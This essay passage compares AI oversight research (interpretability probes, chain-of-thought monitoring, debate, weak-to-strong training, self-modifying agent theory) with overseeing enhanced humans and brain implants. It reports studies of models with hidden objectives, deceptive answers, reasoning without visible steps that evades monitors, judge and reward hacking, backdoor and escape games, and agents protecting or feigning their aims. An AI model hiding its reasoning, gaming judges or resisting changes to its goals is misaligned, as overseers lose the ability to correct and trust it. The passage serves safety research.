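Sparse autoencoders deal with a different difficulty. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains, an autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training minimises

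squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the sizes of the numbers in the longer list

where a larger λ leaves fewer numbers above zero. Ideally, each number then stands for one concept. Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023) turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. The method needs no labels, but it does need a huge and varied set of activations, preferably from every neuron in the layer.

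To learn whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Suppose a model completes one sentence by placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris and another by placing the Colosseum in Rome. Researchers rerun the Colosseum sentence, but at one layer they paste in the activations from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the answer changes to Paris, the pasted activations carried the location. To do this, researchers must be able to rerun the model exactly and overwrite any activation.

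Researchers have far less access to the inside of a brain than to the inside of an AI. The largest implant in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) had 384 electrodes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but it measures blood oxygen in small cubes called voxels, and blood oxygen lags several seconds behind the activity of neurons. The table divides the brain's 86 billion neurons by the number of places each method measures, and the corresponding figure for an AI is one.

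| Method | Places measured | Neurons per place |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex | 384 | 224 million |
| Magnetic sensors around the head | 306 | 281 million |
| fMRI with 3-millimetre voxels | about 44,000 | 2 million |

An implanted electrode actually picks up a few neurons near its tip and misses the rest, while a voxel blurs about two million together.

Nobody can rerun a brain from the same starting point. A person who sees a picture twice remembers it the second time, and electrode readings drift over a session. Editing brain activity is cruder still, since current from an electrode makes all the nearby neurons fire together. James Marshel and colleagues (2019) were more precise in mice. They used light to switch on chosen neurons that respond to stripes at a particular angle, and the mice behaved as if they had seen those stripes. But the researchers first had to make the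 neurons sensitive to light and put a window in each mouse's skull.

### Using the tools on brain recordings

Linear probes carry over almost unchanged, because neuroscientists have long used the same method, which they call decoding. Kunz and colleagues worked with four people who had severe speech impairments and implants in the motor cortex. When one woman silently said one of seven short words, a simple classifier identified it 73 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 98 per cent when she tried to say the words aloud.

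Kunz and colleagues also found a direction v in the recordings that separated attempted from imagined speech. They removed it by replacing each recording x with

x − (x·v)v

where v has length 1. A classifier could still identify the word about as well, but it became much worse at telling whether the person had tried to say it. AI researchers make the same edit inside a running network and watch its behaviour change. Kunz and colleagues could edit only the recording, so their result shows what the classifier relied on and leaves open what the brain relied on.

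Sparse autoencoders have their roots in neuroscience. Olshausen and Field showed in the 1990s that sparse coding could explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) recounts. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies the method to brain data by inserting an autoencoder into a network trained on recordings from 256 mice. The autoencoder's features describe how the network processes the recordings, but they don't necessarily describe how a mouse sees.

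For people with implants, the limited coverage of the electrodes may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. At 50 sets of readings a second, Card's participant would have produced 684 million sets in his 3,800 hours of use. But all of them come from 256 electrodes in areas that control speech, so an autoencoder could at best find features of speech.

Features can also look meaningful when they are not. The 2025 paper on random transformers found that automated scores for features do not distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights. Features found in a brain recording should have to pass at least that comparison.

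Language models resemble the brain closely enough to help with decoding. Researchers play stories to someone in a scanner, take a model's activations for each word, and fit a linear formula that predicts the response in each voxel. They then test the formula on a story they didn't use to fit it. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) found that, in some datasets, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that wasn't noise. Untrained versions of the models also did fairly well, so a good fit doesn't prove that the model and the brain work in the same way.

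*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) matches signals from 19 scalp electrodes to a language model's representations of text. This works only if researchers know what the person was reading. Spontaneous thoughts have no text to match, so it is much harder to train a decoder on private thinking.

### How much inner speech can a decoder recover?

Inner speech looked like a weaker version of attempted speech in the motor cortex, so Kunz and colleagues could train their sentence decoder mostly on attempted speech, adding at most an hour of imagined sentences. The participants then imagined sentences shown on a screen while the decoder decoded them in real time.

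Other researchers have tried different brain areas and sensors. Wandelt and colleagues (2024) had two people silently say one of eight words, two of them made up (*Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*). Zhao, Wang and colleagues recorded imagined speech from the surface of the brain (*Neural hierarchy for coding articulatory dynamics in speech imagery and production*). A Czech blog post by Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka (2026), *„Čtení myšlenek“?*, gives the published results, which came from nine people having surgery for brain tumours.

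Meta's researchers did not use surgery. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Levy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 35 healthy volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them while magnetic sensors or scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

| Signal | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in motor cortex | Imagined sentences, 50-word vocabulary | 14–33% of words wrong |
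| Electrodes in motor cortex | Imagined sentences, 125,000-word vocabulary | 26–54% of words wrong |
| Electrodes in supramarginal gyrus | One of eight imagined words | 79% correct in one person, 23% in the other (chance 12.5%) |
| Electrodes on the surface | Imagined syllables | 80% correct (chance 17%) |
| Magnetic sensors | Typed sentences | 29% of characters wrong |
| Scalp electrodes | Typed sentences | 65% of characters wrong |

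The Meta result is impressive for a method without surgery, but the software decoded typing rather than silent thought. Dolan (2026) explains in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* that the software analysed a half-second window around each keystroke, so the volunteers were already moving their fingers. Research on inner speech with scalp electrodes is at an earlier stage. According to *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (2026), nobody had previously tested the same deep network on more than one set of inner-speech recordings.

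Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech they hadn't asked participants to produce. They had two people count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them how to count, and the decoder picked up numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. When participants thought freely about a favourite film quotation or their morning routine, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish that output, partly to protect the participants' privacy.

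They then tested two ways of keeping private thoughts private. The first was to train a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. This worked on recordings but still needs a live test. The second was to keep the decoder locked until the user silently said the password "chitty chitty bang bang". In a live test with one participant, the decoder was right about the password 79 times out of 80 (98.75 per cent). Both methods prevent accidental disclosure, but anyone who controlled the device's software could turn them off, so users would also need legal protection for their brain data.

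### Could a scan expose a lie or a hidden aim?

People are poor at spotting lies. *Deceptively simple* reports that they were right about 54 per cent of the time across nearly 24,500 judgements, when guessing would usually score 50. Studies of lie detection with fMRI often report accuracy of 90 per cent or more, but *Integrating Brain Science and Law* points out that they use willing, fairly relaxed volunteers.

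Most of these studies look for signs of conflict, on the theory that a liar has to hold back the truth. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes looking instead for signs of familiarity, for instance when a suspect sees a picture of the crime scene. Both methods rely on a doubtful inference. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* argues that activity in a brain region doesn't prove that someone is lying, because the same region takes part in many kinds of thinking. An honest person under suspicion may also feel conflict, and an innocent person may recognize the scene from a visit on another day.

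The tests are easy to beat. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues (2011) showed volunteers a series of dates and scanned them while they concealed that one was their own birthday. The scans detected the concealment in every volunteer. When the volunteers secretly moved a finger or toe on seeing certain other dates, accuracy fell to 33 per cent.

*Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* covers the history of "brain fingerprinting", which uses scalp electrodes to look for a brain wave that follows recognition of something meaningful. Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues (2004) taught people to make small secret responses to irrelevant items in a test of this kind, and the detection rate fell from 82 to 18 per cent. An enhanced person would presumably learn such tricks quickly.

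Even a scan that nobody could fool would flag many harmless people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 enhanced people are dangerous, and the scan classifies both dangerous and harmless people correctly 90 per cent of the time. It would flag 9 of the dangerous people and 99 of the harmless ones, so only about one in 12 flagged people would be dangerous.

Decoders of meaning also depend on the person's cooperation. Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023) trained one on about 16 hours of fMRI recordings from each of three people and recovered the gist of stories they heard. It barely worked on anyone whose data it hadn't been trained on, and people could disrupt it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

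A hidden aim is harder to detect than a lie, because someone can keep an aim secret without saying anything false. A probe for hidden aims would need labelled examples, which researchers can create only in AI. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Investigators of an enhanced person would be in much the same position as the fourth team, except that their subject could also refuse to talk.

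Probes have also done well at detecting lies in AI. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set a probe to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, and it caught 95 to 99 per cent of a model's deceptive answers. Most of those answers came from staged situations, and the researchers did not think the probe was good enough to rely on. But they could keep testing it on the same model as often as they liked.

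### Comparison with an AI's written reasoning

The AI counterpart to inner speech is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A second AI can check that text for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends this check as one safeguard among several, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassurance, since a model that can't control its written reasoning will find it hard to hide a plan there.

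That reassurance is already weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute (AISI), December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One such property is that agents need to write out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models in the tests could only solve problems that would take such a student 6 minutes.

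OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. These are imperfect signs of how easily a model could hide something, but they agree with AISI's results.

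People can reason without words and choose which words to think, and the password experiment depends on this control. Reading a person's inner speech would therefore be like monitoring an AI that knows about the monitor and can leave things out, except that the transcript would also contain many errors. Developers have the exact text of an AI's reasoning, and if that text stops being informative, they can still probe the model's activations. Brain recordings don't provide a second source as complete as those activations.

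### What brain research could contribute

AI safety research also draws on neuroscience. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues (2024) regard humans as an attractive model for safe AI because people cope well with unfamiliar conditions, explore fairly safely, understand what others mean and can cooperate. They evaluate several approaches, including training AI on brain data, copying parts of the brain's architecture and using neuroscientists' methods to interpret artificial neural networks.

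A commentary in The Transmitter points out that neuroscientists still know little about some of the abilities that matter most here, such as how the brain balances competing rewards and how people simulate other minds. Answers would be even more useful if people were enhancing their brains, because doctors could apply them directly. An AI company would have to translate a finding about reward into software, and the translation might fail, while a doctor could use it to predict whether a new drug will cause compulsive gambling, as dopamine agonists can.

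Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, is trying to explain where kindness and spite come from. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no information about the world and learns from experience. The steering system, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified reactions, including the drives behind compassion, friendship and the sense of justice.

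Genes can't specify which pattern of activity in the cortex will come to mean "someone is insulting me", yet that pattern has to trigger the right reaction. Byrnes proposes that the brain starts with crude built-in detectors that respond to simple visual cues, such as the sight of another person. The amygdala then learns which thoughts tend to accompany those cues, and eventually a thought can trigger the reaction by itself.

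Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* agrees with Byrnes that some of the most relevant insights for aligning AI will come from studying how the steering system trains the rest of the brain. The theory is more directly useful for enhancement because, if it is right, a treatment that improved the cortex and left the hypothalamus and brainstem alone would be much less likely to damage someone's conscience than one that altered all three.

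Relying on this has two problems. Genetic variants that raise intelligence may not act on the cortex alone, and an unchanged steering system might respond differently to a changed cortex. Most people already feel more for one injured child than for thousands described by a statistic, and someone who thought about humanity in very abstract terms might rarely have thoughts that trigger compassion. Byrnes calls his account a sketch, so the first task is to test it. Some patients already have stimulators near these regions, and researchers could measure how these patients react to other people with the current on and off.

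### Verdicts by route

In brain-computer interfaces, interpretability carries over to the decoder because engineers can record everything inside it, rerun it on the same signals and edit it. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they checked whether their cursor decoder contained information about the target's position. Interpretability carries over only partly to the user's brain. Probes can recover intended words and movements from activity near the electrodes, but nobody has shown that they can recover what a person is trying to achieve in life.

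Interpretability is no longer useful as a safety check for people enhanced by drugs or genetics, because they carry no device that records their brains, and a scan works only if they cooperate. Research on social instincts is more useful for this route than for the others, because these treatments act on the brain itself and could change what people care about.

In a human-AI team, interpretability carries over fully to the AI but reveals almost nothing about the person. AISI's results make it more important for the AI, since written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. But someone planning a crime could divide the work into requests that each look innocent, and the AI's activations might then contain no trace of the plan. Investigators would have a better chance of finding the plan by reading all the requests together.

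## Does research on supervising stronger AI carry over?

Reading all of a person's requests together helps only if the reader can work out what they add up to, which gets harder as the person or AI becomes more able than the reader. Scalable oversight is meant to help judges supervise people or AIs more able than themselves. Most of its methods examine answers and arguments without needing access to the mind that produced them, so they might also work on enhanced people. Enhancement could help too, by producing better judges.

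### Three ways to supervise a stronger system

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of an AI defend opposite answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy. Suppose one copy reports the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, too many for the judge to check. It states the value it reached halfway, and its opponent says which half contains a mistake. They keep splitting the disputed half this way, and after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check.

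*The Oversight Game* notes that, in theory, if both sides of a debate argue perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class includes problems that a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory but that might take it billions of years. The result assumes that the judge gets those checks right and isn't swayed by style.

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in the same year. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers train the AI to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses the improved AI on harder questions. The person has to divide problems well and notice when the parts don't fit together, because training can carry an early mistake into every later round. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes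 a related method, recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on human judgements take over part of the judging.

In weak-to-strong training, the judge only supplies labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual experiment. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, have it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also train a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best score it could have reached (the ceiling). The result is

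performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 60 per cent of the gap. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) found that a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model.

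The student can outdo its supervisor because it already knows much of what the task requires, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. It must also avoid learning the supervisor's mistakes, and *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory in which the method works when the student cannot fit them. A careless judge may therefore do less harm than a consistently biased one. For example, if people always prefer confident answers, a strong student will learn to sound confident. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that a supervisor's errors do far more damage when the new examples differ from those it was trained on, as they would if people had to judge superhuman work.

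### How much does a better judge buy?

A better supervisor helps. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), student models improved more when the supervisor was closer to them in size. But niplav objects that a brain-computer interface would improve supervision only by a constant factor. If it made people twice as good at supervising AI, an AI twice as capable would cancel the gain. Even a factor of two may be too high, since an infinitely fast interface made the engineer in the earlier example only 1.25 times as fast. The objection applies equally to a drug or genetic treatment that raises ability once.

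Chess ratings make the objection precise. Under the standard Elo formula, a judge with rating J who faces an AI with rating A has

probability that the judge wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((A − J)/400))

A judge 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of contests. If enhancement adds 100 points, the judge is 300 behind and wins about 15 per cent of them. When the next model is 100 points stronger, the figure returns to 9 per cent. This formula depends only on the difference between the ratings, so niplav's objection holds exactly.

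Real contests follow the formula less neatly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in four games between an overseer and an opponent. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it. In Debate, a judge hears two models and has to choose the right answer. The researchers rated each model separately in each role and compared those ratings with its general ability.

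| Game | Effect of general ability on the overseer's rating | Effect on the opponent's rating | Estimated success when 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Larger rise | Smaller rise | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rise | Almost none | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Small rise | Large rise | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rise | Almost none | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 90 per cent of the time would all work only 73 per cent of the time.

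The simple formula fails because a point of general ability is not worth the same to both sides. If it adds m_J points to the judge's rating in a game and m_A to the AI's, a judge's gain of g points of general ability is cancelled only when the AI gains

g × m_J ÷ m_A

If m_J is four times m_A, the AI must gain 400 points to cancel a 100-point enhancement. In Backdoor Code the ratio is well below one, so an AI gain of well under 100 points would cancel the same enhancement. However, the stronger models there were mainly better at writing backdoors that worked, and those backdoors were no harder to spot than weaker models' working backdoors.

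Engels and colleagues also allow for ratings that level off. Below some minimum ability, a player can't play the game at all, so a small enhancement makes no difference. Above some maximum, more ability doesn't help, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. Enhancement therefore helps most between these levels, in games where added ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. The success rates are still discouraging, but they come from AI overseers and from models playing a role, so we can't use them to predict how an enhanced person would do.

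*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the model it supervises. An AI judge without an answer key rewarded small models for their answers to school maths problems. The judges accepted more and more answers, but the models' accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end, while the gap in ability predicted this less well. If that held generally, an enhanced human judge would keep much of the benefit of enhancement as AI improved. But nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they supervised, and 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's ability from the effect of its lead.

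A better method can also make up for a weaker judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on hard maths problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. When a second copy of the model criticised each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, up from 72.6 without one. Training with the answer key gave 77.3 per cent. When the judge was even weaker, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round of debate compensated. The researchers had to limit critics to 150 words or fewer because critics without a limit won almost every time by writing at length.

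A one-time gain could be enough if AI stayed at a fixed level. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If such a limit held AI at 400 points above ordinary people, a 300-point enhancement would raise a judge's chance of winning from 9 to 36 per cent. If five judges made independent mistakes, the chance that at least one would win would be 89 per cent with the enhancement and 38 per cent without it. This is a good answer to niplav for as long as the limit lasts. However, the limit would have to be set relative to unenhanced people, or it would rise along with the judges.

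### When people judge debates

No experiment has tested an enhanced judge, so the best evidence comes from ordinary people who get help from AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known science and technology. About half of them began with a false belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

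| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

A single adviser that is wrong can talk people out of a correct answer. In Rahman's study, only 49 per cent of judges who started with the right answer kept it when an adviser argued for a false one. Debate reduces this danger because an opponent has a reason to point out the error.

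In Carro's experiments, letting judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Combining the judges' separate votes gave the best results. Weaker AI judges mostly did not benefit from debate, so results with AI judges, such as Kenton's, may not apply to people.

People also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective puzzles. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only changes that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in an ordinary debate, but training an AI to win debates would also favour tactics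 that sway judges.

A cleverer judge might resist such tricks better but gain less from debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of AI debaters and weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Enhancement could make a judge better at checking but also reduce the critic's advantage over the judge. A single critique produced most of the benefit, so a busy human judge might not need to sit through several rounds.

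### Relying too much on the AI

Help from AI can also make a judge worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of using human raters.

In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent. Using the AI's rating when it was confident and a majority vote of people for the other 280 sentences raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent, because people were right on 71.3 per cent of those 280 and the AI on 60.5 per cent.

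They next gave people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages worked best. When the AI was right, people with this help scored 79.3 per cent, compared with 71.3 without it, and when the AI was wrong the help did no harm. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored as much as 86 per cent when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

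More information does not always help people supervise AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who researched a language model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A BCI that delivered search results faster might only speed this up. The paper also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues that had an optimistic result: people with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people alone. Participants may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. Enhanced people might know more, but this advantage shrinks as models learn more too.

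Jain's raters got better with practice, which is the closest thing to an experiment on enhanced judges. Their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. After that, the quotations no longer helped, and showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. Practice is only a mild form of enhancement, but the result suggests that researchers would need to retest these aids on more able judges.

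### Could ordinary people supervise enhanced ones?

Courts already use a form of debate, in which two lawyers argue assigned sides before jurors who could not have investigated the case themselves. Courts have the same weaknesses, since Liu and colleagues cite evidence that even trained judges show anchoring. If Carro's result holds for juries, counting jurors' individual votes before they deliberate might work better than asking them to agree.

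One advantage of AI debate is that both sides are copies of the same model, so they are equally able. In court, a brilliant defendant would outmatch an ordinary prosecutor, who would need help from an enhanced expert. Developers can also tell an AI which side to take. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models can defend positions they don't hold, though they are more persuasive when they agree with them. Lawyers can also defend positions they don't hold, but a fair court can't make a defendant argue for her own guilt. The enhanced expert might deliberately argue badly to protect a friend or enhanced people as a group.

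Peer review needs reviewers close to the author's level, and they see only what the author submits. Other scientists can repeat an experiment, but that doesn't show what the author chose to leave out. An audit is more like amplification. The auditor divides a company's accounts into entries that a junior colleague can check, picks some at random, and forms an overall opinion from the results. This can expose a false invoice but will probably miss a plan whose parts all look innocent.

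Many oversight methods also rely on repetition. Jain and colleagues ran their AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the answers agreed. Carro and colleagues swapped the order of the arguments to cancel any advantage from speaking first. Nobody can ask an enhanced person the same question 50 times and get 50 independent answers. Weak-to-strong training doesn't carry over at all, because it requires retraining the stronger party. Teachers do produce pupils who outdo them, but they can't train another copy of the pupil to find out how much their own mistakes held the first one back.

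Poor detection also weakens deterrence. In the earlier off-switch example, a penalty of more than 1 was enough to make an enhanced person ask first if she was certain to be caught. If auditors catch her with probability q, the penalty has to be more than 1/q, which is about 11.1 when q is 9 per cent and about 6.7 when it is 15 per cent. Enhancing the auditors a little would therefore help, provided someone could still enforce the penalty.

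Making the stronger party prove its claims in small steps is the approach that carries over best. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees that depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose these rates are at most 20 and 10 per cent. A false claim then passes one check at most 30 per cent of the time, and all of five independent checks at most 0.24 per cent.

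This calculation works equally well for a claim made by a person, because it doesn't require copying or resetting her. If she refuses to answer, the judge can treat the refusal as a failed check. The method suits a claim such as "this program has no security holes", but it is little use for "this treaty is fair to everyone", because nobody has a reliable series of checks for that.

### Verdicts by route

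Scalable oversight research carries over to brain-computer interfaces when the user is supervising AI, because the same methods apply. A faster connection alone will probably add little, since judges need to resist persuasive wrong answers more often than they need to read faster. A useful experiment would have people judge the same debates through an implant and on a screen, then compare how many wrong answers they accept each way. If the user needs supervising, others can log and rerun the software's part of the work but not the user's.

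Research on supervising stronger AI carries over in part to people enhanced by drugs or genetics. They could use all of its methods to supervise AI, although the supervision aids would need new tests. When ordinary people supervise enhanced people, random audits and step-by-step proofs still work on claims that someone can check. Debate works only if an equally able opponent is willing to argue honestly against the enhanced person, and weak-to-strong training is no longer useful.

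Research on supervising stronger AI carries over to human-AI teams, and Jain's raters were already such a team. Judges should see the AI's evidence before its verdict, and developers should keep checking whether the AI's help still improves the judges' decisions. Outsiders who supervise a team can give the AI the same instructions again to see whether its answer changes, but they can't repeat this test on the person who wrote the instructions, so they would have to audit that person as they would anyone else.

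## Does theory about self-changing agents apply to people?

An audit can catch what an enhanced person is doing this year, but her next treatment may change her aims, as some Parkinson's drugs already do to patients. Researchers have studied an abstract version of this problem for nearly twenty years, asking when an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its present aims. Their proofs assume a kind of mind that people don't have, but some of the reasoning around the proofs still applies to people, especially about when to make a promise and who should enforce it.

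### Why an agent would protect its aims

An agent judges any change to itself by its current aims, as Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Suppose an agent loves books, and an arsonist offers to make it love burning them. The agent refuses because it can foresee that its later self would burn its books, however much that later self would enjoy doing so.

The argument assumes that the agent has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. If the agent switches to a different function, its later self will pick whatever outcome scores highest on the new one. That outcome can't score higher on the old function than the one an equally able agent would have picked using the old function, so by its present standards the agent gains nothing from the switch.

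This assumes that nobody else reacts to the agent's aims. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes an exception, in which an agent adds a taste for revenge to its utility function and shows this to its rivals, who then leave it alone. Häggström (2020) announced a paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy on similar cases. In one, an AI can't fool its programmers, so it genuinely adopts friendly aims to win their trust. An ambitious enhanced person might do the same if others could detect pretence. Brain scans can't yet detect it, so pretending would be easier than changing aims.

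The argument also fits people badly because their wants conflict. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could waste a lifetime driving in circles. He expects a self-improving agent to remove such contradictions. But dropping any one of the three preferences would remove this one, and each choice puts a different city first. An enhanced person who resolved her conflicting feelings about loyalty and fairness could end up with any of several sets of values, each consistent and partly hers. She can't use a theory about preserving a utility function to choose among them, because she had no single function to preserve.

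### Trusting a cleverer successor

An agent that rewrites itself also has to trust the result. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. In the simplest version, an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check every future action in advance, or it would have no need of the successor. So it has to accept a general principle:

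if the successor can prove that an action is safe, then the action is safe

The successor uses the same logic as the agent, so to trust the successor's proofs, the agent must trust its own. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. A consistent system of logic that includes arithmetic can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The agent could trust a successor with weaker logic, but that successor would then have to build one with even weaker logic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around part of the problem.

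People don't demand proof before trusting their future selves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that reason with probabilities and aren't affected by Löb's theorem. It proves that under certain conditions such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. In the paper's most realistic version, each rewrite can change only one decision, whereas an increase in intelligence would change nearly all of them. The agent must also know how good its future choice will be before it knows what it will choose, which the paper compares to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. Demski and colleagues think such theorems are still far from offering much practical advice.

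Formal guarantees matter most for a mind that changes itself very often. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining a person's values, someone who makes ten changes has a 99 per cent chance of keeping their values intact, while someone who makes 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance. An emulated person might make 1,000 changes in a month, but someone with a living brain probably never would.

### When the old concepts stop making sense

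Even an agent that protects its goals can lose track of what they mean. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything it believes exists.

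In de Blanc's simpler worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five positions. De Blanc's method searches for the translation between the two models that lets each predict the other as accurately as possible. The old right-hand end corresponds to the new one, so the agent still wants to stand there. The positions in between correspond less exactly. Under the same translation, an agent that had wanted the third position from the left would value the new fourth position fully and the new third about half as much.

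De Blanc notes that people face such crises too. Suppose a woman believes in respecting other people's choices. After enhancement, she can predict most choices from a person's mood and upbringing, and can change them with a well-placed remark. She might decide that respect means leaving people alone, or steering them towards what they would choose on a calmer day. She could sincerely believe that either one is her old ideal, but the second would allow her to manipulate everyone she meets.

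She can't use de Blanc's method to choose, because nobody can write her two views of the world as tables of probabilities. As a cruder check, she could record before treatment how she would decide fifty specific cases, and other people could ask her to decide them again afterwards. A changed answer wouldn't prove that her values had got worse, but she would have to explain it.

### Gandhi and the pills

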